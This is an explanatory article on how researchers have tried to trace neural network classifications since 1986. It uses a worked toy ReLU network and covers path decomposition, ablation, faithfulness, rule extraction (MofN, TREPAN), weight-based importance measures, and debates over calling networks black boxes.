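# Tracing how neural networks reach a classification: what has been tried since 1986 and what it has shown

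## What a trained classifier computes, and what tracing it means

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple arithmetic. A classifier is a network whose input describes something, such as the pixels of a photograph, and whose output is a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" and "dog". The class with the highest score is the network's classification. The numbers that determine these scores are found from examples by a training procedure, not written by a person, and the network can sort photographs accurately even though its makers cannot say how. Since the 1980s, researchers have tried to trace how a network gets from a particular input to a class, work now called interpretability or explainability.

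### Neurons, weights and training

The basic element is the neuron, or unit. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The sum may also include a bias, which is a learned constant. The function's output is the neuron's activation. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the layered arrangement that later classifiers share. It has input units at the bottom, output units at the top and, between them, one or more layers of "hidden" units, whose values the task does not specify.

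Many image classifiers use a fixed function called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into zero. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) found that deep image networks with ReLUs trained several times faster than equivalent networks with the older S-shaped functions.

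Training starts from small random weights. The procedure runs an example through the network and compares the outputs y with the desired outputs d, for instance through the error E = ½ Σ (y − d)². It then computes how much E would change if each weight changed slightly, using the chain rule to work backwards from the output layer. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε sets the step size, and repeats the cycle. AlexNet, the network of Krizhevsky and colleagues, has 60 million weights and biases and sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Training it took five to six days and about 90 passes through 1.2 million labelled photographs. Such a procedure does not require hidden neurons to stand for anything a person would recognise.

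### A network small enough to work by hand

The following network has two inputs, three hidden neurons, two classes and no biases. Its weights are invented for illustration.

- h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(−x1 + x2)
- h3 = ReLU(x1 + 2·x2)
- cat = 2·h1 + 3·h2 − h3
- dog = −h1 + h2 + h3

For the input x1 = 3, x2 = 1, the first hidden neuron gives h1 = ReLU(6 − 1) = 5. The sum for h2 is −3 + 1 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The last hidden neuron gives h3 = 3 + 2 = 5. The cat score is 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 and the dog score is −5 + 0 + 5 = 0, so the class is cat. Classifiers commonly convert scores into probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Here, cat gets a probability of about 99.3%.

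The cat score also splits into contributions, one for each path. A path is a chain of connections from one input, through one neuron per layer, to one output. If every neuron on the path is active, meaning that its sum is positive, the path contributes the input multiplied by every weight along the way. Otherwise it contributes nothing.

| Path to "cat" | Input × weights | Active? | Contribution |
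|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 | 3 × 2 × 2 | yes | +12 |
| x2 → h1 | 1 × (−1) × 2 | yes | −2 |
| x1 → h2 | 3 × (−1) × 3 | no | 0 |
| x2 → h2 | 1 × 1 × 3 | no | 0 |
| x1 → h3 | 3 × 1 × (−1) | yes | −3 |
| x2 → h3 | 1 × 2 × (−1) | yes | −2 |

The four active paths sum to 12 − 2 − 3 − 2 = 5, exactly the cat score. The same holds for a ReLU network of any depth. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, derive the general formula, which without biases reads:

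score of class c = Σ over all paths p that end at c of x(p) · W(p) · G(p)

Here x(p) is the input where path p starts, W(p) is the product of the weights along the path, and G(p) is 1 if every hidden neuron on the path is active and 0 otherwise. Biases add terms of the same kind, for paths that start at the neuron with the bias.

The difficulty is all in G(p), because the input determines which neurons are active. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, call this "path selection" and point out that it is the only non-linearity in such a network. Once the input has fixed the set of active neurons, the scores are plain weighted sums of the inputs. In the example, with h1 and h3 on and h2 off, the cat score is 3·x1 − 4·x2. That formula holds only for nearby inputs. If x2 rises from 1 to 4, the formula gives −7 but the network produces −4, because h2 has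 switched on and added 3.

Another advantage of tracing paths rather than single weights or activations is that a path's contribution doesn't depend on how the weights around a hidden unit are scaled. If we double the two weights that lead into h1 and halve the two that lead out of it, h1 rises from 5 to 10 while both scores stay the same, so the size of a hidden activation is partly arbitrary. The contribution of each path stays the same under this rescaling. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) uses this property to speed up training.

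Ablation, or deliberately switching off part of a network, is another way to examine the same decision. Setting h1 to zero and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the cat score to −5 and raises the dog score to 5, so the class changes to dog. The new cat score can be calculated from the table, since the two paths through h1 contributed 12 − 2 = 10 and 5 − 10 = −5. Setting h3 to zero instead raises the cat score to 10 and lowers the dog score to −5. Ablating h2 changes nothing for this input, though it would for the input with x2 = 4.

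### How the number of paths grows

The network in the worked example has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 paths, six to each class. When every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, the number of paths is the product of the layer widths, so each new layer multiplies it by that layer's width.

AlexNet takes 150,528 input numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colours), and its successive layers have 290,400, 186,624, 64,896, 64,896, 43,264, 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 neurons. Multiplying all these numbers together gives about 2.5 × 10^40, which is an upper limit on the number of paths from the inputs to the class scores. The actual number is lower because the first five layers are convolutional, so each of their neurons takes inputs only from a small window of the layer before. A neuron in the third layer, for example, has 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 incoming connections. The last three layers are fully connected,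 so 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, paths lead from each number that enters them to the score of a single class.

Lebeurrier and colleagues counted the paths in several standard networks exactly. They set every weight to 1, which gives every path the value 1, and a single run of the network then adds them up. (In the worked network, with both inputs also set to 1, each hidden neuron gives 2 and each class scores 6, for a total of 12 paths.) Their counts are for small images of 32 × 32 pixels. VGG-16 and the ResNets are widely used image classifiers from the years after AlexNet.

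| Network | Weights and biases | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers of 500 neurons | 2.0 million | 3.84 × 10^12 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 2.24 × 10^53 |
| VGG-16 | 138.4 million | 5.89 × 10^54 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 2.64 × 10^136 |

The number of paths depends far more on a network's depth than on its size. ResNet-50 has less than a fifth as many weights as VGG-16 but more than 10^81 times as many paths. Inactive neurons reduce the number of paths only a little. Glorot and colleagues report that about half the hidden neurons in a newly initialised ReLU network output zero. If half of each layer is inactive in the network with three hidden layers of 500 neurons, one path in eight stays active, which leaves 480 billion.

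The network adds up each neuron's inputs once and passes on the total instead of computing each path separately, so its work grows with the number of connections. The sum over paths is exact, but a network of any practical size has too many paths for a list of them to be useful. Tracing a decision therefore has to mean finding a manageable set of inputs, neurons or connections that accounts for most of the result, and showing that the rest matters little. Some methods, such as relevance propagation, pass the score back layer by layer and divide it among the pixels, while researchers studying circuits look for small groups of neurons that carry out an identifiable step.

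Selecting only some paths omits evidence, even in the small example. Reporting only the paths through h1 identifies the neuron that makes the class cat, but those paths sum to 10, while the actual score is 5. Lim and colleagues choose subsets of neurons that favour the class in question because, they argue, mixing supporting and opposing paths makes an explanation confusing. This makes the explanation clearer but leaves out the opposing evidence.

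### Three claims behind the word "incomprehensible"

People who call a network incomprehensible, or a "black box", may mean that nobody can see its numbers, that nobody can follow its steps, or that those steps can't be described briefly. These claims are independent, and some are much better supported than others.

Whether someone can see a network's numbers depends on access. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and for one that is proprietary. When a company keeps its weights secret, outsiders can't read them, but its own engineers can. The claim that the numbers can't be seen is therefore false for anyone who holds the weights. They can also record every activation in the network, for any input, as often as they like.

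Whether a network's steps can be followed depends on who is following them. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls the strict standard "simulatability", meaning that a person could take the input and the weights and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The worked network meets this standard because it needs only twelve multiplications. AlexNet's published layer sizes imply roughly 720 million for one photograph, which would take a person about 23 years at one per second. A computer can easily carry out and log the same steps, so the obstacle is human time. Lipton observes that a large enough linear model or decision tree also fails this test and can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

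The remaining claim, that no short account exists, is the serious one. A short account is easy to find for the worked network, which classifies any two positive inputs as cat exactly when x1 is more than 1.75 times x2. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that anything comparable exists for networks with human-like abilities. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a compact way to judge a Go position, and most attempts to write one down have failed. They argue that image recognition resembles Go because most of what a classifier has to store is detail about a complicated world. They cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train AlexNet. These attempts had not readily got below about 100,000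 free parameters, and the smaller networks were no easier for a person to understand.

This is a conjecture backed by the compression methods of 2019, and Lillicrap and Kording allow that it may yet be possible to understand such a network meaningfully. Their standard is also demanding, because they ask for a description of the whole network good enough to do the network's job. A trace of one decision needs to cover only what mattered for one input, so it could be short even where the full description is hopelessly long. For the input (3, 1), "h1 added 10 to the cat score and h3 took away 5" is a complete account of how the hidden layer produced that score.

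The parts of a short account must also mean something. Lipton treats this as a separate requirement, "decomposability", which means that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Anyone can check that h1 is 2·x1 − x2, but arithmetic alone is not enough to determine whether a neuron in a real classifier corresponds to an ear, a texture or nothing that has a name.

### Correlation, ablation and faithfulness

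Suppose a researcher suspects that h3 helps to produce the class cat. The easiest test is to compare the neuron's activation with the cat score over many inputs. For (3, 1), (6, 2) and (9, 3), h3 is 5, 10 and 15, and so is the cat score. Despite this perfect correlation, h3 lowers the cat score. The weight from h3 to cat is −1, and ablating h3 raises the score in all three cases. The two rise together because both depend on the same inputs. A researcher can use correlation to choose which neurons to examine, but not to tell whether a neuron produces a result, merely accompanies it or works against it.

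Ablation is an experiment, so it gives evidence about causes, but what it measures is narrower than it may appear. When h1 is set to zero for the input (3, 1), the hidden layer holds the values 0, 0 and 5. No input can produce that combination, because h1 and h2 are both zero only if neither x1 nor x2 is positive, and then h3 is zero too. The flip to dog shows how the network behaves with h1 removed, but it is a less certain guide to how the intact network treats any real input. Coarse ablations also leave much unexplained. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that removing any one of AlexNet's middle layers reduced accuracy by about 2%, which is good evidence that those layers matter but doesn't show what they do for a given photograph.

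Removing an input can give a different measure of its contribution than summing over its paths. The paths that start at x1 contribute 12 − 3 = 9 to the cat score, and subtracting that would leave −4. Setting x1 to zero gives a cat score of 1 and a dog score of 3, because the change switches h1 off and h2 on. Removing x1 therefore lowers the cat score by 4, not 9. Both figures are correct, because the sum over paths divides up the score the network actually produced, while removing x1 compares that score with the score for a different input.

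Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define an explanation's faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and its plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have one without the other. They suggest that the worst outcome may be an explanation that is convincing but false, such as one shown to a judge with a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human opinion, because people who could tell whether an explanation was right would not need it.

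The tests they describe use ablation. If an explanation marks certain inputs as important, deleting them should change the decision (comprehensiveness), and keeping only them should preserve it (sufficiency). The explanation "x1 made this a cat" passes both tests. Deleting x1 changes the class to dog, and keeping only x1 gives a cat score of 9 and a dog score of −3. But Jacovi and Goldberg note that tests of this kind rely on the assumption that inputs contribute independently, which they do not necessarily endorse. The small network violates this assumption. Deleting x1 lowers the cat score by 4 and deleting x2 raises it by 4, so the two effects sum to zero, although the score to be explained is 5.

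Researchers have also not settled what an explanation has to be faithful to. The rule "cat when x1 is more than 1.75 times x2" gives the same class as the network for every pair of positive inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg found that part of the literature assumes two models must reason the same way if they always make the same predictions. On that assumption the rule is perfectly faithful, but it doesn't show which hidden neurons produced the class. Because any explanation shorter than the model loses information, Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs, and they recommend judging faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can assess it only through indirect measures whose results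 vary across tasks and models.

### The parts of a language model

A language model is a classifier whose input is text and whose classes are all the possible next pieces of text. The text enters as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model converts each token into a list of numbers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents the rest as a running sum, in which every layer adds something to the list at each token's position. Attention heads carry information between positions. Each head computes how much weight to give to the current position and every earlier one, combines the numbers from those positions using the weights, and adds the result to the current position. MLP layers, which consist of ordinary neurons, work on one position at a time. After the last layer, a final set of weights turns the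 list at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Because each head and MLP layer adds its output to the list, a token's score splits into one term for each of them plus one for the original token, much as the cat score splits into a part from h1 and a part from h3. Splitting the score further into paths is harder than in a ReLU network, because an attention head multiplies what passes through it by an amount that changes with the text, while a ReLU neuron on a path is either on or off.

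## 1986 to 2011: small networks read through their units, rules and weights

Researchers were already examining the insides of trained networks in 1986, the year Rumelhart and colleagues published their training procedure, back-propagation. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network on two family trees and used a picture of its weights to work out what some of its hidden units stood for. Over the next 25 years, other researchers converted networks into if-then rules, imitated them with decision trees and calculated the importance of each input from the weights.

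### Hidden units for nationality, generation and branch

Hinton's two family trees, one English and one Italian, each have 12 people and share the same structure, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. The network must complete statements such as "Colin has aunt ..." by turning on the output unit for every correct person, in this example both of Colin's aunts.

The network has 24 input units, one for each person, and 12 more for relationships such as father, niece and husband. Each group feeds its own set of six hidden units. Both sets feed 12 central units, which feed another six. Those six feed 24 output units, one for each person. Even this small network, with 576 connections, has 373,248 paths from an input to an output. Because each person has a separate input unit, nothing in the input indicates that two people are alike in age, nationality or anything else.

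The two trees contain 104 facts of this kind. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them for 1,500 passes, until it answered all 100 correctly, and then tested it on the other four. It got all four right in one run and three in another that started from different random weights. Memorised associations could not have produced these answers, because the first person in each held-out fact had appeared in training with other answers but never with the correct one.

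Hinton examined the 24 weights into each of the six hidden units that receive the first person's name to find out what the network had learned about people. Unit 1 mainly separates the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encodes generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and unit 6 encodes the branch of the family. The training examples do not explicitly include any of these properties. Most of the other units do not encode nationality, so the network represents an English person and their Italian counterpart almost identically and can apply what it learns about one family tree to the other.

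None of the six units for the first person encodes sex, which surprised Hinton at first. The likely reason is that each of the 12 relationship words already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), so the first person's sex adds no information. One of the six hidden units for relationships encodes only the sex of the answer. Someone guessing the units' meanings from general knowledge of families would probably have expected one of them to encode the first person's sex.

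Hinton could also describe what a unit stands for by which people turn it on and which don't, without asking whether the network understands a word like "old". Anyone can list both groups when there are 24 possible inputs, but nobody can do so for all possible photographs.

The result was clear partly because of how the network was trained. "To make it easier to interpret the weights", Hinton shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update, so that a weight stayed large only if it kept reducing the error. Without this "weight decay", the network needed only 573 passes to reach a negligible error. Weight decay could also make the network harder to interpret, because it sometimes split one unit's job between two units with similar weights of half the size. This happened because weight decay favours a small sum of squared weights, and two weights of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than one weight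 of 1.

The labels are based on the weights alone, since Hinton reports no ablation. In all four held-out cases, the network also slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other tree, which is some indirect evidence that it used the shared representation. But the weight pictures cover only the first layer of connections, so they show how the network encodes Colin and "aunt" separately, not how the 12 central units combine the two.

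### Sonar echoes from rock and metal

Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski applied the same kind of inspection to measured data in 1988. Their networks classified sonar echoes as coming from either a metal cylinder or a rock of similar shape. After training on 104 echoes, the best networks classified 90.4% of another 104 correctly. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new echo the class of the most similar training echo, classified 82.7% correctly. Three trained human listeners scored between 88% and 97% on 100 of the signals, although they may have heard information that was missing from the processed data given to the networks.

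Gorman and Sejnowski then related the pattern of weights into the hidden units to particular features of the signal. According to Wisniewski, DeLong and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring the capacity of neural networks to recognize objects from dolphin echoes*, these features were similar to the ones that human listeners reported using. The agreement is encouraging because the listeners' reports were independent of the network, but it is better evidence that the features are useful for the task than that the network relied on them for any given echo. The reports are also an imperfect standard because, as Wisniewski and colleagues point out, people may use cues they lack the words to describe, such as a combination of loudness and pitch over time.

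### The black-box complaint of the 1990s

Despite these successes, researchers in the early 1990s routinely described networks as opaque. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, wrote that a trained network "is essentially a 'black box'". They compared it to Pierre de Fermat, who wrote in a margin that he had found a wonderful proof but did not give it. They were concerned that people can't easily be confident in a network whose decisions they don't understand, and that what the network has learned is almost impossible to transfer to another kind of system. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, called the representations that networks learn "usually incomprehensible to humans".

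Both pairs had full access to their networks' weights, and the networks were tiny by later standards. One of Towell and Shavlik's had about 3,000 connections, and Craven and Shavlik's had a single hidden layer of at most 40 units. The complaint therefore predates deep learning, and it was that people lacked a short, meaningful account of the network, not that the network was secret or too large. Both pairs tried to supply that account by translating the network into a form people could already read.

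### Turning units into rules

Towell and Shavlik designed their networks to be partly readable from the start. Their system, KBANN, builds a network from a set of rules about a subject, with a hidden unit for each intermediate conclusion. It gives large weights to connections for the conditions named in a rule, and adds other connections with small weights so the network can learn something new. Training on examples adjusts the weights, and the last stage extracts a corrected set of rules.

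Extraction relies on the assumption that every unit is either on, with an activation near 1, or off, with an activation near 0. Each connection then carries either its full weight or nothing. A unit turns on when the weights on its connections from active units add up to more than a threshold (the unit's bias), so it behaves like a yes-or-no rule. The assumption was reasonable for the S-shaped activation functions of the time, which Towell and Shavlik could make steep enough to resemble a switch. They also assumed that training leaves the meaning of each hidden unit roughly unchanged, so that the extracted rules can keep the original names.

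The on/off assumption does not hold for ReLU networks like the one in the earlier example. The inputs (3, 1) and (3, 2) both switch h1 and h3 on and leave h2 off, yet the network classifies the first as cat and the second as dog. The class depends on how strongly the units are active, which an on/off rule does not record.

If the assumption holds, the most direct way to find the rules is to search through combinations of connections. Towell and Shavlik call their version of this search SUBSET and use it as a baseline. The simplest form of the search first checks whether any single connection can push a unit over its threshold whatever the other inputs do. It then checks pairs, groups of three and so on, writes each sufficient group as a rule, and deletes any redundant rules.

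The search grows exponentially because a unit with n connections has 2^n subsets of connections. Twenty connections give about a million subsets, and a unit connected to all 228 inputs of Towell and Shavlik's network for recognising gene promoters would have about 4 × 10^68. Computer scientists have since proved that some related searches are hard in general. Practical versions therefore limit the search. Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano, who used a similar method in 1988, allowed at most four conditions per rule and still obtained more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs. SUBSET instead limits how many combinations it collects for each unit.

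A long list of rules can also hide a simple pattern. Suppose unit A receives connections from B, C and D with a weight of 2 each and from E with a weight of −2, and its threshold is 3. (These numbers are only an illustration.) The search produces four rules:

- if B and C and D, then A
- if B and C and not E, then A
- if B and D and not E, then A
- if C and D and not E, then A

Towell and Shavlik noticed that a single rule covers all four rules: "if 3 of {B, C, D, not E} then A". The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. A rule that requires any five of ten conditions replaces 252 ordinary rules.

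### The six steps of MofN

Their own method, MofN, searches directly for rules of the form "if M of these N conditions are true". It treats connections with similar weights as interchangeable, so it can count them instead of trying every combination.

1. Group the connections into each unit by weight, merging the closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Replace every weight in a group with the group's average.
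3. Remove the groups that never matter. Some groups are too weak to change whether the unit turns on. To find others, the program sets each group's signal to zero for every training example and removes the group if the unit's state never changes qualitatively.
4. Retrain the thresholds with the weights frozen, because the earlier steps may have changed when a unit turns on.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with the threshold.
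6. Where possible, rewrite that rule without weights.

In one example, a unit has three connections with a weight of about 6.1 and four with a weight of about 1.1. Two strong connections alone add up to 12.2, which is enough to turn the unit on, but one strong connection plus all four weak ones reaches only 10.5, which is not. The weak connections can therefore be removed, and the rule becomes "2 of 3", meaning that the unit turns on when at least two of the three strong connections are active.

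The last step can turn one rule into several. In Towell and Shavlik's example, a unit turns on when 5.1 times the number of true conditions among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. The unit therefore turns on when at least two of the first group are true, or at least one of the first and two of the second, or all three of the second. If the rewriting would take more than five rules, the program keeps the weighted version.

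The third step of MofN includes a small ablation experiment, so the method does more than read weights. MofN is also much faster than SUBSET, because its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of connections per unit, while SUBSET's grows exponentially.

### What the rules captured on two DNA problems

Towell and Shavlik tested both methods on two DNA problems. In the first, the network classified sequences of 57 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, by whether they were promoters, sites where the cell begins to read a gene. The data held 53 promoters and 53 other sequences. The 14 starting rules, taken from the biological literature, were so strict that they recognised none of the promoters. The second problem was to find splice junctions, the borders between the parts of a gene that the cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. The data held 1,000 sequences of 60 nucleotides, and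 the starting rules, 21 textbook rules, classified 61% of them correctly.

On promoters, the MofN rules classified unseen sequences significantly better than the rules from SUBSET and from three methods that learn rules without a network. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the networks they came from. On splice junctions, MofN, the networks and two of the three methods without a network did not differ significantly in accuracy, while SUBSET did much worse. The third method could not handle the problem. The rule sets also differed greatly in size.

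| Problem | Method | Rules | Same answer as the network | Same answer when the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | SUBSET | 322 | 87% | 24% |
| Promoters | MofN | fewer than 14 | 99% | 10% |
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 364 | 86% | 38% |
| Splice junctions | MofN | fewer than 21 | 93% | 31% |

The agreement figures are for training examples, and the rule counts for MofN leave out the final rewriting, which can add rules. When Towell and Shavlik trained a promoter network on all 106 examples, MofN reduced its roughly 3,000 connections to nine rules. They admit that these rules are "somewhat murky", since several still contain weighted sums, but they still learned something about biology from them. The original rules required the DNA to have a certain twist as well as the right letters at two binding sites, and the trained network had learned to ignore the twist. One rule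 learner that didn't use a network also dropped the twist requirement, so the omission was unlikely to be a quirk of the extraction method.

The last column of the table shows that when the promoter network misclassified an example, the MofN rules gave the same answer only 10% of the time, so they do little to explain the network's errors. The percentages in this column are based on few cases, because the network made few errors on its training examples. But Towell and Shavlik offer a convincing explanation, which is that extraction removes many weak connections that can together change an answer. Some of these connections reflect accidents of the training data, so removing them can make the rules at least as accurate as the network but less faithful to it.

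Towell and Shavlik also tested extraction on invented problems whose correct rules were known. The task was to recognise members of an imaginary class among 432 figures described by six properties, such as head shape and jacket colour. They built networks from deliberately corrupted rules, trained them and checked whether extraction recovered the correct ones. On the first problem, MofN recovered the original rules exactly in four of five trials and added some useless conditions in the other. On the harder problem, where exactly two of six conditions must hold, MofN extracted the right rule whenever the network learned the class. But the networks failed to learn the training data under seven of the 15 corruptions, and in those cases the extraction methods rarely recovered the rule.

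These results show that a trained network can hold a rule that people can read and a program can find. But they apply to networks that started out as rules, which Towell and Shavlik list as a limitation. They also warn that training can change what a unit stands for, especially when the starting rules lack a concept the task requires. DNA, they add, may suit the method unusually well. A protein can bind to DNA when enough of several possible chemical bonds form, which is an "M of N" condition.

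### Questioning the network from outside

Craven and Shavlik's program, TREPAN, doesn't need a special network because it uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It runs inputs through the network to get their classes, then builds a decision tree to reproduce those classes. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a class.

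TREPAN first replaces the labels of the training examples with the network's answers, including the wrong ones. It then grows a decision tree one question at a time, each time extending the branch where agreement with the network could increase most. It scores each open branch by multiplying the fraction of inputs that reach it by the fraction of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that receives 40% of inputs and disagrees with the network on 20% of them scores 0.08, so TREPAN extends it before a branch that receives 10% and disagrees on half, which scores 0.05.

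Ordinary tree-building programs run short of data as the branches divide. TREPAN generates new examples that fit the branch and uses the network to classify them, so it can base each question on at least 1,000 examples. The questions may take the "M of N" form. TREPAN stops dividing a branch when almost every example in it belongs to one class, and stops altogether when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

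Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data, on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters, finding protein-coding regions of DNA, and predicting US Congress members' parties from their votes. They measured accuracy and agreement with the network on examples not used to train it.

| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN agreement with network | Questions in tree (C4.5 / TREPAN) |
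|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Congress votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

Trees copied from a network were more accurate than trees learned from the data alone, although on promoters the difference was not statistically significant. They were also smaller, especially on the protein-coding problem, but "M of N" questions are longer than ordinary ones, so their advantage in readability is smaller than their advantage in size. No tree agreed completely with its network, and on promoters the tree gave a different answer for about one sequence in seven.

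Because TREPAN needs only the network's outputs, it works with any architecture and training method, and Craven and Shavlik note that it could be applied to other opaque classifiers. For the same reason, it can't show which hidden units produced a decision. For the small cat-and-dog network, TREPAN would have to approximate the slanted boundary, x1 = 1.75·x2, with a staircase of thresholds on x1 and x2, and none of its tests would involve h1, h2 or h3. Another weakness is that TREPAN makes up examples by drawing each feature's value separately, so it may fit part of the tree to the network's outputs for combinations of symptoms that no real patient has.

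### Tracing importance through the weights

Other researchers, many of them ecologists, tried to work out from a network's weights which input variables mattered most. The simplest tool is the neural interpretation diagram, which Stacy and Uygar Özesmi introduced in 1999. It draws every connection as a line whose thickness shows the size of the weight and whose shade shows its sign. A reader can follow the thick lines from an input to an output and multiply the signs along the way, so two negative weights in a row make a positive influence. This is easy for the nine connections behind the cat score, but a diagram of 3,000 lines is unreadable.

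Garson's algorithm, which David Garson published in 1991, condenses the diagram into one percentage per input. It takes each hidden neuron's weight to the output and divides its size among the inputs in proportion to the sizes of their weights into that neuron. It then adds up each input's shares and converts the sums into percentages. If w(i, j) is the weight from input i to hidden neuron j, and v(j) is the weight from j to the output, then before the conversion:

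importance of input i = Σ over j of |v(j)| · |w(i, j)| / Σ over k of |w(k, j)|

The vertical bars mean that the formula ignores signs, so strong evidence for a class and strong evidence against it look the same. Julian Olden and Donald Jackson restored the signs in a 2002 article entitled *Illuminating the "black box"*, a sign that the complaint had survived the 1990s. Their measure multiplies the two weights on each path and adds up the products:

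importance of input i = Σ over j of w(i, j) · v(j)

They also proposed checking the products against chance by retraining the network many times on data with shuffled answers and keeping only the products larger than this retraining usually yields.

Both formulas are easy to apply to the cat score:

| Hidden neuron | Weights from x1 and x2 | Weight to cat | Garson: x1, x2 | Olden: x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
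| h1 | 2, −1 | 2 | 1.33, 0.67 | +4, −2 |
| h2 | −1, 1 | 3 | 1.50, 1.50 | −3, +3 |
| h3 | 1, 2 | −1 | 0.33, 0.67 | −1, −2 |
| Total | | | 3.17, 2.83 | 0, −1 |

Garson's method gives x1 about 53% of the importance and x2 about 47%. Olden's method gives x1 exactly 0 and x2 −1. The 0 suggests that x1 has no influence on the cat score, but for the input (3, 1), the paths from x1 contributed +9.

The rescaling of h1 in the worked example also changes Garson's figures, from 53:47 to 50:50, but leaves Olden's products the same. In 2004, Olden, Michael Joy and Russell Death compared several importance measures on simulated data in which they knew how much each variable mattered, and found that the signed products were the most accurate. The test assessed the importance of variables across a whole dataset, as these methods were designed to do, so it doesn't justify using them to explain a single decision.

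Olden's totals can be wrong for a single decision because the weights are the same for every input but the set of active neurons changes. For the input (3, 1), h2 is off, but Olden's zero for x1 still includes −3 from the path through h2. For the input (3, 4), all three hidden neurons are on, so Olden's totals give the exact cat score, 0 × 3 − 1 × 4 = −4. S-shaped units don't switch off completely, but they respond strongly to a change in some ranges of input and hardly at all in others, so a fixed product of weights is misleading for them too.

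Wisniewski and colleagues found a related limit when they trained 20 networks to recognise wooden, copper and ceramic objects from dolphin-like echoes. Each network had 40 inputs describing the loudness and frequency of the echoes, 30 hidden units and three outputs. The average sizes of the weights from the inputs showed that the networks depended on a mixture of loudness and frequency, but not how a network used these inputs to identify each object. The researchers therefore examined the hidden units with the strongest connections to each output.

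Olden's totals for the cat score can be corrected for the input (3, 1) by leaving out h2, which is off for that input. The totals then change from 0 and −1 to 3 and −4, which are the weights in the formula that holds near (3, 1). Finding out that h2 is off requires running that input through the network.

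## From 2012: why deep networks were called incomprehensible

Most methods from the previous 25 years could not handle AlexNet, the 2012 photograph classifier. It has about 20,000 times as many weights as Towell and Shavlik's promoter network. A single neuron in its third layer has 2,304 incoming connections, so a search like SUBSET would have to consider nearly 4 × 10^693 combinations of connections for that neuron.

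A readable rule needs conditions that mean something, so a faster search would not have solved the problem. In the DNA problems, each input was a nucleotide at a known position, and the hidden units started with names from biologists' rules. AlexNet's inputs are pixel values, and the brightness of one pixel is not evidence of a cat. Older vision programs used features that engineers chose and could name, such as a histogram of colours, but AlexNet learns its own features during training, and nobody labels them.

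The complaint that neural networks are black boxes returned, and between 2013 and 2026 researchers put forward at least seven new arguments for it. These arguments bear differently on the three claims people make when they call a network "incomprehensible": that nobody can see its numbers, that nobody can follow its steps, and that no short account of those steps exists.

### Lacking access and not yet understanding

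At a university event in November 2026, a physicist told the audience that AIs are black boxes because no one fully understands how they work. In the blog post *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026), a hobbyist who studies language models, agrees that no one fully understands them but objects that "black box" suggests no one can look inside. That is true only of people who don't have the weights, such as those who use a model through a company's interface. Henry compares researchers who have the weights with biologists who study the worm *C. elegans*. The biologists have had the wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does.

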